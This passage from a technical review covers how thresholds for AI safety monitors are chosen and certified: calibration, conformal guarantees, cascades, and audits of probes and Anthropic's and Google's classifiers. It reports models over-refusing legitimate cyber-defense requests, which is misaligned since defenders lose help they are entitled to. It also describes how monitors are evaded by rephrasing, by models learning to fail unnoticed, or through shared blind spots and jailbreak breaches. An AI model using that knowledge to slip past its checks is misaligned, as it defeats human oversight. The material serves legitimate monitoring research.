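### What happened when Google changed a weight

In an earlier version of the work, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. They raised it because the probes missed too many attacks. The selected probe had these error rates under each weighting:

| Error | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
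|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Short look-alikes flagged | 2% | 7% |
| Short attacks missed | 17% | 9% |
| Long attacks missed | 10% | 3% |
| Disguised attacks missed | 70% | 42% |

The higher weight roughly tripled the false alarms and cut every miss rate. The threshold may not explain all of the change, because the researchers trained 100 copies of each probe and kept the one with the lowest weighted error, which may have been a different copy for each weight.

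The weights also determined which detector looked best. With misses weighted 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Pro and the selected probe. With misses weighted 1, the probe had the lowest weighted error of the three, followed by Pro and then Flash. The prompted Gemini models have no threshold, so their miss and false-alarm rates were the same in both comparisons.

The researchers chose the weight partly by looking at the error rates an earlier weight produced and deciding they were unacceptable. This is a sensible way to work out what you value when no price exists. But it makes the weighted error less useful as an independent measure of success, because the people who built the probes also adjusted the measure after seeing results.

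### When an alarm makes things worse

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. Raghav needed a stricter threshold for stopping agents than for sending calls to a reviewer. At the stricter threshold, the probe for leaked secrets caught only 21% of leaking calls, compared with 82% at the looser one.

Sometimes no available threshold makes the alarms worth acting on. *RESCUE* calculates this for simulated robots that stop and start again when a monitor raises an alarm. In one setting, the robot failed in 66 of 481 attempts. Every failed attempt ran until its time was up, so stopping it early saved only some time. A false alarm ended an attempt that would have succeeded and made the robot reset and try again.

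The break-even FPR is the rate at which the time lost to false alarms equals the time saved on failures. If the monitor recognises every failure at the very start, it is

break-even FPR = p / (1 − p) × (time saved per failure) / (cost per false alarm)

where p is the share of attempts that fail. Across the settings in the study, even this ideal monitor could afford an FPR of only 2.0% to 3.3%. A real monitor with a target of 5% made completed tasks more expensive on average than never intervening. None of the 15 comparisons with never intervening favoured a real monitor, although most of the same monitors passed conventional tests of accuracy and speed. The result would change if a failing robot could break something, because each caught failure would then save much more.

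A false alarm can also cause a failure. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, imitated a monitor that warns a language model about a mistake in its reasoning. Four small open models solved maths problems step by step and rated their confidence after each step. Theron stopped some solutions right after the first mistake and others after a correct step, replaced the model's rating with 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. In one version, Theron instructed the model to re-examine its work whenever the rating fell below 50%.

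The low rating helped models recover from real mistakes, but it also led them to abandon correct reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went back over its work in 92% of the sound solutions that received the low rating. The break-even precision is the share of warnings that must be correct for the gains to outweigh the losses:

break-even precision = loss on sound steps / (gain on flawed steps + loss on sound steps)

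This has the same form as the cost rule, with the loss on sound steps as C_FP and the gain on flawed steps as C_FN. The table gives the results when models were told to re-examine their work. Gains and losses are percentage-point changes in the share of correct final answers.

| Model | Gain on flawed steps | Loss on sound steps | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% |
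| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |

A monitor with a precision of 50% would therefore improve the answers of Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B but worsen those of the other two. Without the instruction to re-examine, the break-even precisions ranged from 36% to 67%. An operator cannot choose a threshold for such a monitor without testing how the particular model reacts to its warnings.

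A threshold can pass the break-even point without being the best one, because break-even precision concerns the average of all warnings. If a monitor's precision is 50% and the model's break-even is 28%, the warnings help overall, but by the cost rule, those on steps with less than a 28% chance of being wrong do more harm than good. Raising the threshold to remove them would improve the result.

Theron's figures are probably too favourable to monitors. The warning on a flawed solution came exactly at the first mistake, which Claude Opus 5.5 had located with access to the correct solution. Each solution also received only one warning, whereas a monitor that checked every step could also raise false alarms before the first mistake. The figure for Phi-4 is uncertain because it rests on 18 sound solutions and the loss on them was not statistically significant. All four models have fewer than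 15 billion parameters, and larger models may react differently.

### Refused requests from cyber defenders

False alarms on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fall mostly on people who do security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests to language models from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, and all of these refusals were false alarms because every request was for defensive work.

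The study measures refusals by the models themselves, not alarms from a separate detector, so there was no threshold to adjust. But a model that refuses a request makes the same kind of decision as a monitor that blocks one, and both decisions are difficult because harmless and harmful requests overlap. The three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, date from 2024, so the rates do not describe current models.

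The models refused most often in some of the most urgent work. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

The models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised and 11.6% of those that didn't. Differences between the tasks could explain part of this gap, but removing the claim from the same requests lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely.

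The study's 12.2% includes vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional, so the share of outright refusals must be lower. Campbell's summary of the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), instead describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says the share would be higher if vague, unusable answers were included.

Campbell and colleagues argue that such refusals help attackers, who can switch to models without safeguards while defenders in companies usually cannot. Refusal rates alone do not measure how much each refusal harmed a team. One refusal may delay a defender by a minute while they rephrase a question, and another may cause them to lose control of a server during an attack. An automated agent may be unable to rephrase at all.

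An operator can account for this by weighting false alarms on security work separately, as Google did, or by limiting the FPR for each group of users. Gao describes the second option as a budget that the worst-affected group must meet, so that a low average cannot hide a high rate among a few users. Gao did not apply one because several groups in the test data had too few cases for setting and checking a separate threshold.

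## How much data it takes to trust a threshold

The rules for choosing a threshold treat a monitor's recall and FPR at each score as known. But an operator has to estimate both from a limited number of labelled cases, and the rates on new cases may differ from those estimates.

The labelled cases used to choose the threshold form the calibration set. They should not include the monitor's training cases, because a monitor usually separates examples it was trained on better than new ones. They should not include test cases either, because a threshold chosen to suit particular cases will look better on those cases than on others.

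### How far a threshold can miss its target

Suppose the operator in the million-run example wants an FPR of 1% but knows nothing about the bell curves. The operator scores 100 harmless runs and sets the threshold at their highest score. The true FPR may be well above or below 1%, depending on which runs were sampled.

Gao uses a standard result to calculate the spread. If the operator sets the threshold at the r-th highest of m scores from harmless runs and flags only scores above it, the true FPR follows a beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1. Its mean is r/(m + 1), or about 1% in each row below. The result requires independent runs and no tied scores, but the scores don't have to follow a bell curve.

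| Harmless runs | Threshold | True FPR, nine times in ten | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest score | 0.05% to 3.0% | 500 to 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 0.5% to 1.6% | 5,400 to 15,700 |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 0.84% to 1.17% | 8,400 to 11,700 |

With 100 runs, the monitor's recall could be anywhere from 39% to 87%. Ten times as much data makes the range of possible false positive rates only about three times narrower.

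### The fewest harmless cases that can certify an FPR

An operator who has promised an FPR of at most a wants evidence that the true rate is no higher. The best possible evidence from m harmless cases is that none of them raises an alarm. If the true FPR were above a, the chance of this happening with independent cases would be less than (1 − a)ᵐ. For the operator to be wrong with probability at most d, we need

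(1 − a)ᵐ ≤ d

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − a), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

m ≥ ln(d) / ln(1 − a)

| FPR to certify | Cases for 95% confidence | Cases for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false alarm rate is at most a, you need about 3/a harmless cases, even if none of them raises an alarm. To show that the rate is at most 5%, you need 93 cases if one raises an alarm and 124 if two do.

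The cases must also be independent. You learn less about other programmers from 3,000 commands by 30 programmers than from 3,000 commands by 3,000 programmers. In one of Gao's tests, the monitor scored 2,237 actions by an agent working in customer-management software. The actions came from 173 runs, many of which shared a task template. Only 28 templates had a harmless run, so Gao counted 28 harmless cases.

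Thirty thousand harmless runs sounds like a lot to label, but operators of busy products can often skip the labels. If π is the base rate, the share of all runs that raise an alarm is at least (1 − π) × FPR, so

FPR ≤ alarm rate / (1 − π)

In the million-run example, a threshold of 3.09 produces alarms on 0.105% of all runs, while the FPR is 0.1%. The operator can therefore estimate the FPR from the share of runs that raise an alarm, though the estimate will be slightly too high.

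### Why recall is harder to certify

The same formula works for recall, with failures in place of harmless cases. If a monitor catches 59 independent failures out of 59, the operator can be 95% confident that its recall is at least 95%. Catching 299 out of 299 gives the same confidence that recall is at least 99%.

Testing a monitor on a finite number of failures can't prove that its recall is 100%. A monitor that misses one failure in 10,000 has a 97% chance of catching all 299 failures in a test. However many failures a monitor catches in a row, some recall slightly below 100% would explain the result nearly as well.

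At a base rate of one in 10,000, reviewers would have to label about three million randomly chosen runs to find 299 failures, so tests tend to have many harmless cases and few harmful ones. Anthropic's Claude Code monitor had a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 commands, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.5% if the commands were independent. Its miss rate of 17% came from only 52 actions, so the interval is much wider, at about 8% to 30%.

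Developers can make up for a shortage of real failures by writing artificial ones, as several of the studies above did. The calculated guarantee then covers recall only on artificial failures, and real ones may be harder to catch.

### Conformal risk control, step by step

Conformal risk control is a general method for setting a threshold from a calibration set so that the error rate on new cases stays within a limit. Schirmer and colleagues apply it to monitors that score a language model's output as the model writes it. Their scores measure safety, so low values are suspicious. With the scores turned round, the procedure for limiting false alarms is as follows:

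1. Collect n harmless runs and record the highest score in each. Using the highest score accounts for repeated checks within a run.
2. For a candidate threshold t, count the runs whose highest score is above t. Call this number k.
3. Choose the lowest t for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε, where ε is the permitted FPR per run.
4. In use, raise an alarm at the first score above t.

The obvious estimate of the FPR is k/n. The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator accounts for the new harmless run, whose score is not yet known. If we rank the new run and the n old ones by their highest scores, the new run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, provided it is no different in kind from the others. It raises an alarm only if it is among the top k + 1, which has a probability of at most (k + 1)/(n + 1), and this is no more than ε.

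This argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new runs is equally probable. It also relies on the fact that raising the threshold never adds false alarms. It needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed or how good the monitor is.

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 99 harmless runs and a permitted FPR of 1%, the rule sets the threshold at the highest score among those runs. The true FPR is then 1% on average, but it exceeds 1% for about 37% of calibration sets, so an operator who sets a threshold only once may get an FPR above the permitted level.

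### A guarantee for almost every calibration set

Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version. For each candidate threshold, the operator calculates an upper confidence bound U on the true FPR, then picks the lowest threshold for which U ≤ ε. The chosen threshold's true FPR exceeds ε for at most a share δ of calibration sets.

For simple counts of false alarms, U can be the FPR at which the probability of k or fewer false alarms in n independent runs is exactly δ. If k is 0, then (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, and setting U equal to ε gives the earlier formula for the fewest harmless cases. Schirmer and colleagues use the more general Hoeffding-Bentkus bound.

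The next table compares the two guarantees at a permitted FPR of 5%, with δ at 5% and U calculated from counts. The last two columns give the stricter guarantee's average FPR and the recall the detector would have at that FPR in the million-run example.

| Harmless runs | False alarms allowed, average guarantee | False alarms allowed, 95% confidence | Average FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2 | 0 | 1.7% | 81% |
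| 100 | 4 | 1 | 2.0% | 83% |
| 372 | 17 | 11 | 3.2% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 38 | 3.9% | 89% |

A threshold with an FPR of exactly 5% would have a recall of 91%. An operator with little data has to leave a wide safety margin below the permitted FPR, and therefore misses more failures. The average guarantee requires no such margin and can be used with fewer cases, at least 19 for an FPR of 5% or 9,999 for 0.01%.

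Either version can limit misses instead. The operator collects n failures, counts the number j that each candidate threshold misses, and chooses the highest threshold for which (j + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε. Schirmer and colleagues know of no earlier monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a miss rate. In their test on mathematics problems, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms.

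An operator cannot always guarantee both a low FPR and a high recall. In the million-run example, no threshold has an FPR below 1% and a recall above 95%, and a larger calibration set would not create one.

### The guarantee does not make a monitor good

Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on three collections of model output. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B attempted problems from the MATH dataset. Haiku got 90% of its solutions right, and Mistral got 26%. OpenAI's o3-mini labeled each solution as correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the official one, and a small model trained to judge mathematical reasoning scored each step.

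Both versions of risk control kept false alarms within the permitted rate. Among the accumulating tests, only the variant that relies directly on an estimated likelihood ratio exceeded its limit, at permitted FPRs of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. Mistral produced few correct solutions, perhaps too few to estimate the ratio well.

The other two collections contained harmful text. The first was a set of conversations where people had tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour, scored by Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. The second was FineHarm, scored by a small model trained on examples from the same dataset. False alarms stayed within the limits on both, but recall came close to 100% on FineHarm and stayed below 80% with Llama Guard.

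The difference was clearer when the researchers replaced the model that judged Mistral's reasoning with Mistral's own confidence, measured by the least probable token in each step. This takes almost no extra compute because Mistral calculates these probabilities anyway. At a permitted FPR of about 30%, recall was around 50%, compared with more than 90% for the separate judge.

A monitor that scored runs at random would pass the same false-alarm check, because the guarantee covers only harmless runs. Schirmer and colleagues also compared the two scores at permitted false-positive rates between 5% and 50%. Those rates may suit a mathematics tutor whose solutions are often wrong, but they are hundreds of times too high for a failure that affects one run in 10,000.

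### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao used the stricter kind of guarantee, with 95% confidence, to set thresholds for monitors in four settings. The monitors predicted whether a prompt was high-stakes, whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would obey an attacker's instructions hidden in a tool's output, and whether a web agent would fail its task. The table shows the results for probes that read only activations.

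| Event to predict | Harmless units for calibration | FPR and recall, 5% target | FPR and recall, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompt | 69 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| Refusal | 372 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| Obeying an attacker | 100 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| Failing a web task | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

The web-task monitor had only 23 harmless units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% target or the 59 needed for 5%. Its AUROC was 0.87, so it ranked runs fairly well, but no threshold could meet either target with the promised confidence. Gao's procedure left the monitor switched off and did not count the lack of false alarms as a success. The average guarantee would have allowed a threshold at the highest of the 23 scores for either target. But seeing no false alarms on 23 units would not have been strong evidence against a true FPR as high as 12%.

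The high-stakes monitor had just enough calibration data for a 5% FPR target. Its threshold had to be the highest score among the 69 harmless prompts, and its FPR on new prompts was only 1%. A larger calibration set would probably have allowed a lower threshold and better recall.

More data would have barely improved the refusal monitor's recall at the 5% target. Even with no safety margin, recall would have risen only from 72% to 75%, because the scores of refused and answered requests overlap. Of the 969 requests in the published test set, 207 also appeared in the training set, which can make a monitor look better than it is. Removing them lowered recall at the 5% target only to 71%.

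The monitor for attacks on agents failed in another way. Its calibration set was large enough for a 10% target, and its threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 harmless scores. That should have produced about four false alarms on the 75 harmless test units, but there were 14 (18.7%). If the calibration and test units had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more would have been about 0.2%. Two other monitors, one reading text and one combining text with activations, had false alarm rates of 20.0%. The mismatch appeared even though the calibration and test tasks came from the same benchmark, with the same agent and the same kind of attack.

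The monitor that had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases was a secondary one in the same setting, and it averaged activations over the whole request. At the 10% target it caught four of the 38, and it raised no false alarms at either target. With thresholds set on the same 100 units, this monitor flagged almost nothing and three others far exceeded their false-alarm limit.

Gao decided in advance that the attack test needed at least 40 unsafe cases but got only 38, so the paper labels the evidence insufficient. By the sample-size formula, catching none of 38 is still compatible with a recall of up to about 8%. The 18.7% figure has a confidence interval from 10.6% to 29.3%. Both agent tests used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The audit gives good reason to check thresholds on new data, but it can't be used to estimate how often activation monitors fail in general.

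### Monitors that could never raise an alarm

Even a large calibration set may not help an operator if the detector can give only a few different scores. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to warn that an AI agent was about to fail. To make the monitors easier to inspect, they also converted each network into a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as the run proceeds. Each state has one risk score, so an automaton with 20 states can give at most 20 different scores.

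On WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, the calibration set had 136 successful runs. With a permitted false positive rate of 10%, the conformal rule allowed at most 12 of them to raise an alarm. But between 15 and 62 of those runs, depending on the automaton, passed through the state with the highest risk, so any threshold low enough to flag that state would have caused too many false alarms. The rule therefore set the threshold above every possible score, and the automata never raised an alarm.

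The same thing happened to 25 of the 72 automata in Huang and colleagues' tables, 12 on WebArena and 13 on a coding benchmark. Their FPR was 0%, which would look excellent to anyone who did not check recall. The WebArena automata kept at least 90% of the networks' area under the precision–recall curve, so poor ranking was not the cause.

Finer scores mostly solved the problem. When Huang and colleagues let the coding automata have 80 to 167 states instead of 9 to 14, the number that raised no alarms fell from 13 of 24 to one. Another remedy is to choose randomly between tied cases, as the Neyman–Pearson lemma sometimes requires. If 31 of 136 successful runs reach the riskiest state, the monitor could flag a random 12 in 31 of the runs that reach it. This would keep it near its false-alarm limit, but it would miss 19 in 31 of the failures that reach that state.

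The networks gave almost every run a different score, so their thresholds could be set close to the allowed false-alarm rate. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, their FPRs on new runs ranged from 10.8% to 13.1%, against a target of 10%. The calibration and test sets each had roughly 700 successful runs, so chance alone could explain an excess this large. Networks calibrated on the same runs also tend to miss the target in the same direction.

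### Wrong labels

All these calculations assume the labels are correct. In the million-run example, if 1% of the calibration runs labelled harmless were really failures, an operator aiming for an FPR of 1% would count alarms on those failures as false and raise the threshold from 2.33 to about 2.67. The true FPR would be 0.4%, and recall would fall from 75% to 63%.

Labelling mistakes among the failures can do more damage. Suppose the operator wants to catch 95% of failures, but 10% of the calibration cases labelled as failures are harmless. A monitor that caught every real failure and flagged none of the harmless cases would appear to catch only 90%. To reach an apparent 95%, the operator would have to lower the threshold from 1.36 to about −0.03, which would raise false alarms from 88,000 to about 512,000 a day.

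More data does not help in either case, because the same share of a larger set would be wrong. Having two people label each example and examining their disagreements can help, particularly near the threshold.

### Changed traffic and monitors under pressure

A calibration set contains only past runs, and harmless runs may score differently after a company releases a new feature, attracts a different group of users or updates the model. If their average score rose from 0 to 0.5 in the million-run example, a threshold of 3.09 would produce about 4,800 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. The operator would notice the change at once and could recalibrate on recent traffic.

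A drop in recall is much harder to notice. Suppose instead that a new kind of failure replaces the old one, and the average score of failures falls from 3 to 2. Recall at the same threshold falls from 46% to 14%, but total alarms fall only from about 1,046 to 1,014 a day. Chance alone moves the daily count by about 30 in either direction.

Some changes happen because of the monitor. A user who wants forbidden help can rephrase a request until no alarm goes off, then share the wording that worked. Developers may also train a model to avoid alarms, either deliberately or by discarding runs the monitor flagged. The model may then learn to behave better, or to fail in ways the monitor scores as harmless.

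This kind of adaptation weakens the guaranteed limit on misses more than the one on false alarms. The limit on misses assumes that future failures resemble those in the calibration set, which stops being true when a user or model adapts. Recalibrating on recent attacks helps only until attackers change their methods again. The limit on false alarms depends only on harmless runs, and people with harmless requests have little reason to imitate attackers.

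### Counting the failures nobody noticed

Once a monitor is in use, reviewers can measure its precision by checking its alarms. Estimating recall is harder, because the missed failures are hidden among a very large number of harmless runs.

In March 2026, OpenAI said that a monitor of its internal coding agents had flagged every case its staff had reported. This is encouraging, because a monitor that missed cases obvious to its users would be inadequate. But the result does not measure how many failures both the monitor and the staff missed.

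Suppose agents cause 100 failures, 40 obvious and 60 subtle. The monitor catches all the obvious ones and 20 of the subtle ones, and staff report only the obvious ones. The monitor has flagged 100% of the reported cases, but its recall over all 100 failures is 60%.

Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Applied to failures, the formula is

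estimated failures = flagged failures × reported failures / failures both flagged and reported

In the example, this gives 60 × 40 / 40 = 60 failures instead of 100. The formula assumes that the monitor is no more likely to catch failures the staff notice than failures they miss. When that assumption is wrong, it is usually because the monitor is more likely to catch the failures the staff notice, and the estimate of recall is then too high.

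A random audit of unflagged runs avoids this problem, but reviewers have to read a very large number of runs when failures are rare. In the million-run example, a monitor with an FPR of 1% misses about 25 failures a day, or one in every 40,000 unflagged runs. Reviewers who read 120,000 of these runs would expect to find about three failures. If they found exactly three, the 95% confidence interval for recall would still run from about 51% to 94%. They would also have to recognise every failure they read.

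Reviewers can find more failures by concentrating on runs that score just below the threshold. In the example, about 18 of the 25 missed failures score between 1.5 and 2.33, along with about 57,000 harmless runs, so reviewers would find about one failure in every 3,100 runs in that range. To estimate the total, they count each failure as one divided by the probability of sampling it, so a failure from a group in which they read one run in ten counts as ten.

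Evaluators still have to sample some runs with very low scores, because leaving them out would mean assuming that the monitor never gives a failure a very low score. But a single failure in that sample would count as thousands in the estimate and make it very uncertain.

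## Combining detectors and softening the response to an alarm

When no threshold on a monitor gives acceptable error rates, an operator can add a second detector or respond to alarms in a way that does less damage when the alarm is false. How much a second detector helps depends mostly on whether it makes different mistakes from the first.

### Requiring both detectors, or either one

Let r₁ and f₁ be the first detector's recall and FPR, and r₂ and f₂ the second's. Suppose their errors are independent, so that among failures, and also among harmless runs, one detector's verdict tells us nothing about the other's. If the system raises an alarm only when both detectors fire, the rates multiply:

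recall = r₁ × r₂

FPR = f₁ × f₂

If either detector is enough, a run escapes only when both stay silent:

recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

FPR = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

The table shows both rules for a first detector with 99% recall and a 10% FPR, and a second with 95% recall and a 1% FPR. The last two columns are based on a million runs a day, of which 100 are failures.

| Rule | Recall | FPR | False alarms a day | Precision |
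|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 99% | 10% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Second detector alone | 95% | 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both must fire | 94% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.6% |
| Either is enough | 99.95% | 10.9% | 109,000 | 0.09% |

Compared with the second detector alone, requiring both loses about one failure a day and removes nine tenths of the false alarms.

The second detector doesn't have to read every run. In a cascade, a cheap first stage reads everything and passes on what it flags, and a costlier second stage decides. This raises the same alarms as requiring both, but the second stage reads only about 100,000 runs. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per run and the first passes on a share q, then

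average cost per run = c₁ + q × c₂

The first stage caps the recall of the whole cascade. If it flags only 80% of failures, even a perfect second stage can't catch more than 80%. The operator should therefore set the first threshold low and accept many false positives, since each one takes some computation but doesn't yet bother a user.

### When detectors share blind spots

The 0.1% in the table depends heavily on the two detectors' false alarms being independent. Without independence, the FPR of the "both" rule could be anywhere from 0 to 1%. It reaches 1% if the first detector also flags every harmless run that the second one flags, in which case the first stage removes none of the second's false alarms.

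Suppose 1% of harmless runs are legitimate security work that looks like an attack. The first detector flags 90% of these runs and the second flags half. Both flag other harmless runs less often, so their overall FPRs are 10% and 1%. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of run, both detectors flag the same run in about 0.5% of harmless runs. This produces 5,000 false alarms a day, instead of the 1,000 expected if their errors were independent across all harmless runs, and most of them affect people doing security work.

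In this example, the second detector wrongly flags about 5% of the harmless runs it receives, although its FPR on all traffic is 1%. An operator should therefore test a second stage on the runs that the first stage sends to it.

The detectors miss 1% and 5% of failures, so the "both" rule catches between 94% and 95% of them, whether or not the misses are independent. Independence matters much more under the "either" rule. That rule misses 0.05% of failures if the misses are independent, but 1%, twenty times as many, if the second detector also misses everything the first one misses. People who look for requests that get past one detector may find some that get past both.

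### Averaging scores and deferring doubtful cases

Requiring both detectors throws away information, because a very high score from one can't make up for a score just below the threshold from the other. An ensemble combines the scores first and then applies one threshold. Suppose two monitors each have the bell-curve scores of the million-run example, with independent errors. The likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up:

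log L(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 9

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule is a threshold on the sum of the scores. These are the recalls at an FPR of 0.1%:

| Rule | Recall |
|---|---|
| One monitor | 46% |
| Alarm if either score is high | 62% |
| Alarm if both scores are high | 76% |
| Alarm if the sum is high | 88% |

If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the recall of the summed score falls to about 65%. At a correlation of 0.9, it is 50%, barely better than one monitor.

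A cascade can also have two thresholds. The first stage clears runs that score below the lower threshold, raises an alarm on those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the second stage. In the million-run example, the operator could set the thresholds at 1.5 and 4.25 and use an independent second stage with a recall of 95% and an FPR of 1%. The system would catch about 89 failures a day with about 680 false alarms. With the same number of false alarms, the first monitor alone would catch about 42.

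### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system at Anthropic that is both a cascade and an ensemble. It guards Claude against requests, including jailbreaks, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in three steps:

1. A probe reads Claude's activations in every conversation while Claude writes its answer.
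2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the conversation. Anthropic made this classifier by training Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, for the task.
3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's, and refuses if the total is too high.

Cunningham and colleagues tried this on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. It was a shadow deployment, meaning that the system classified traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Even if every flag was a mistake, the false positive rate was about 0.05%.

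Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first version of the company's classifiers, a drop of 87%. The 0.38% comes from an earlier study, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a newer build of the old design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

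| System | Relative computing cost | Serious breaches per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

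The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it, and its main advantage is that it uses less compute. In the cascade of two language models, the first stage uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade uses on average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on everything. A probe as the first stage uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, which lowers the average to about 0.055. This is the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the first version added 23.7%.

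The probe also makes different mistakes from the language models. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break the safeguards, its scores correlated less with a language model's scores than two language models' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's score with one language model's stopped more attacks than averaging two language models' scores, even though the second pairing takes more compute. The researchers chose the weights for averaging on the same test data, so this advantage may be somewhat inflated. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions than the language model did, which is a good reason to escalate its alarms instead of refusing at once.

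To test robustness, Anthropic had people try to extract answers to eight forbidden questions. It counted an approach as a serious breach if it got more than five of them answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious breach of the final system and no approach that worked on all eight questions.

If attempts are independent, one breach gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 28 breaches per million attempts, which includes the old design's rate of 18.7. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the bounties and some questions between tests. The bounty hunters who attacked the cascade of two language models found no approach that worked on all eight questions either, but experts outside that programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools. Failing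 to find one in a limited test is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds on the cyberattack prompts for which they had built their probes. The probe classified the clear cases, and the rest went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of cases went to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also outperform Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of Flash's inference cost.

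This is plausible because the two detectors fail on different prompts. The selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash but missed twice as many disguised attacks. Deferring more cases to Flash past the best point raised the error again, because Flash's classifications then replaced the probe's on cases the probe had classified well.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the apparent ranking of the methods. They also used the test data to find the best amount of deferral, which slightly favours the cascade.

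### A second stage that discards true alarms

A second stage also rejects some of the failures that the first stage found. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured this loss in a simulation of a large company's computer network. Detectors combined weak signs of an intrusion into alerts, and a language model then closed the alerts it judged harmless. The detectors found 39 of the 73 attacks simulated over a day and a half.

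| Second stage | Attacks still flagged | Detected attacks lost | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 0 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 22 | 17 | 2.7 |
| Flash-lite, allowed to close only some alerts | 28 | 11 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 | 27 | 12 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4, with severe signals sent straight to analysts | 30 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 4, with tools to investigate | 30 | 9 | 9.3 |

Recall fell from 53% to between 30% and 41%. An operator who tracked only precision would have missed the drop, because flash-lite raised the precision of the alerts from 57% to 88%. Canale also warns against counting closed alerts instead of lost attacks. An attack often sets off several alerts, and analysts can still find it as long as one of those alerts stays open.

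Another pipeline lost far less. Its detectors followed links between people, devices and programs, so an attack usually triggered several alerts. A fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close the others only if it stated a confidence of at least 90%. Over three simulations, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Gemini 4's decisions could have caused only 25 of those to be missed, and it lost none of them while cutting false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

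In three new simulations, false alarms again averaged 5.8 a day, but Gemini 4 lost four detected attacks. The fixed rule also can't make up for a poor second stage. A small model trained for the job lost 15 of the same 25 attacks. It stated a confidence of 90% on every alert, so the confidence requirement had no effect.

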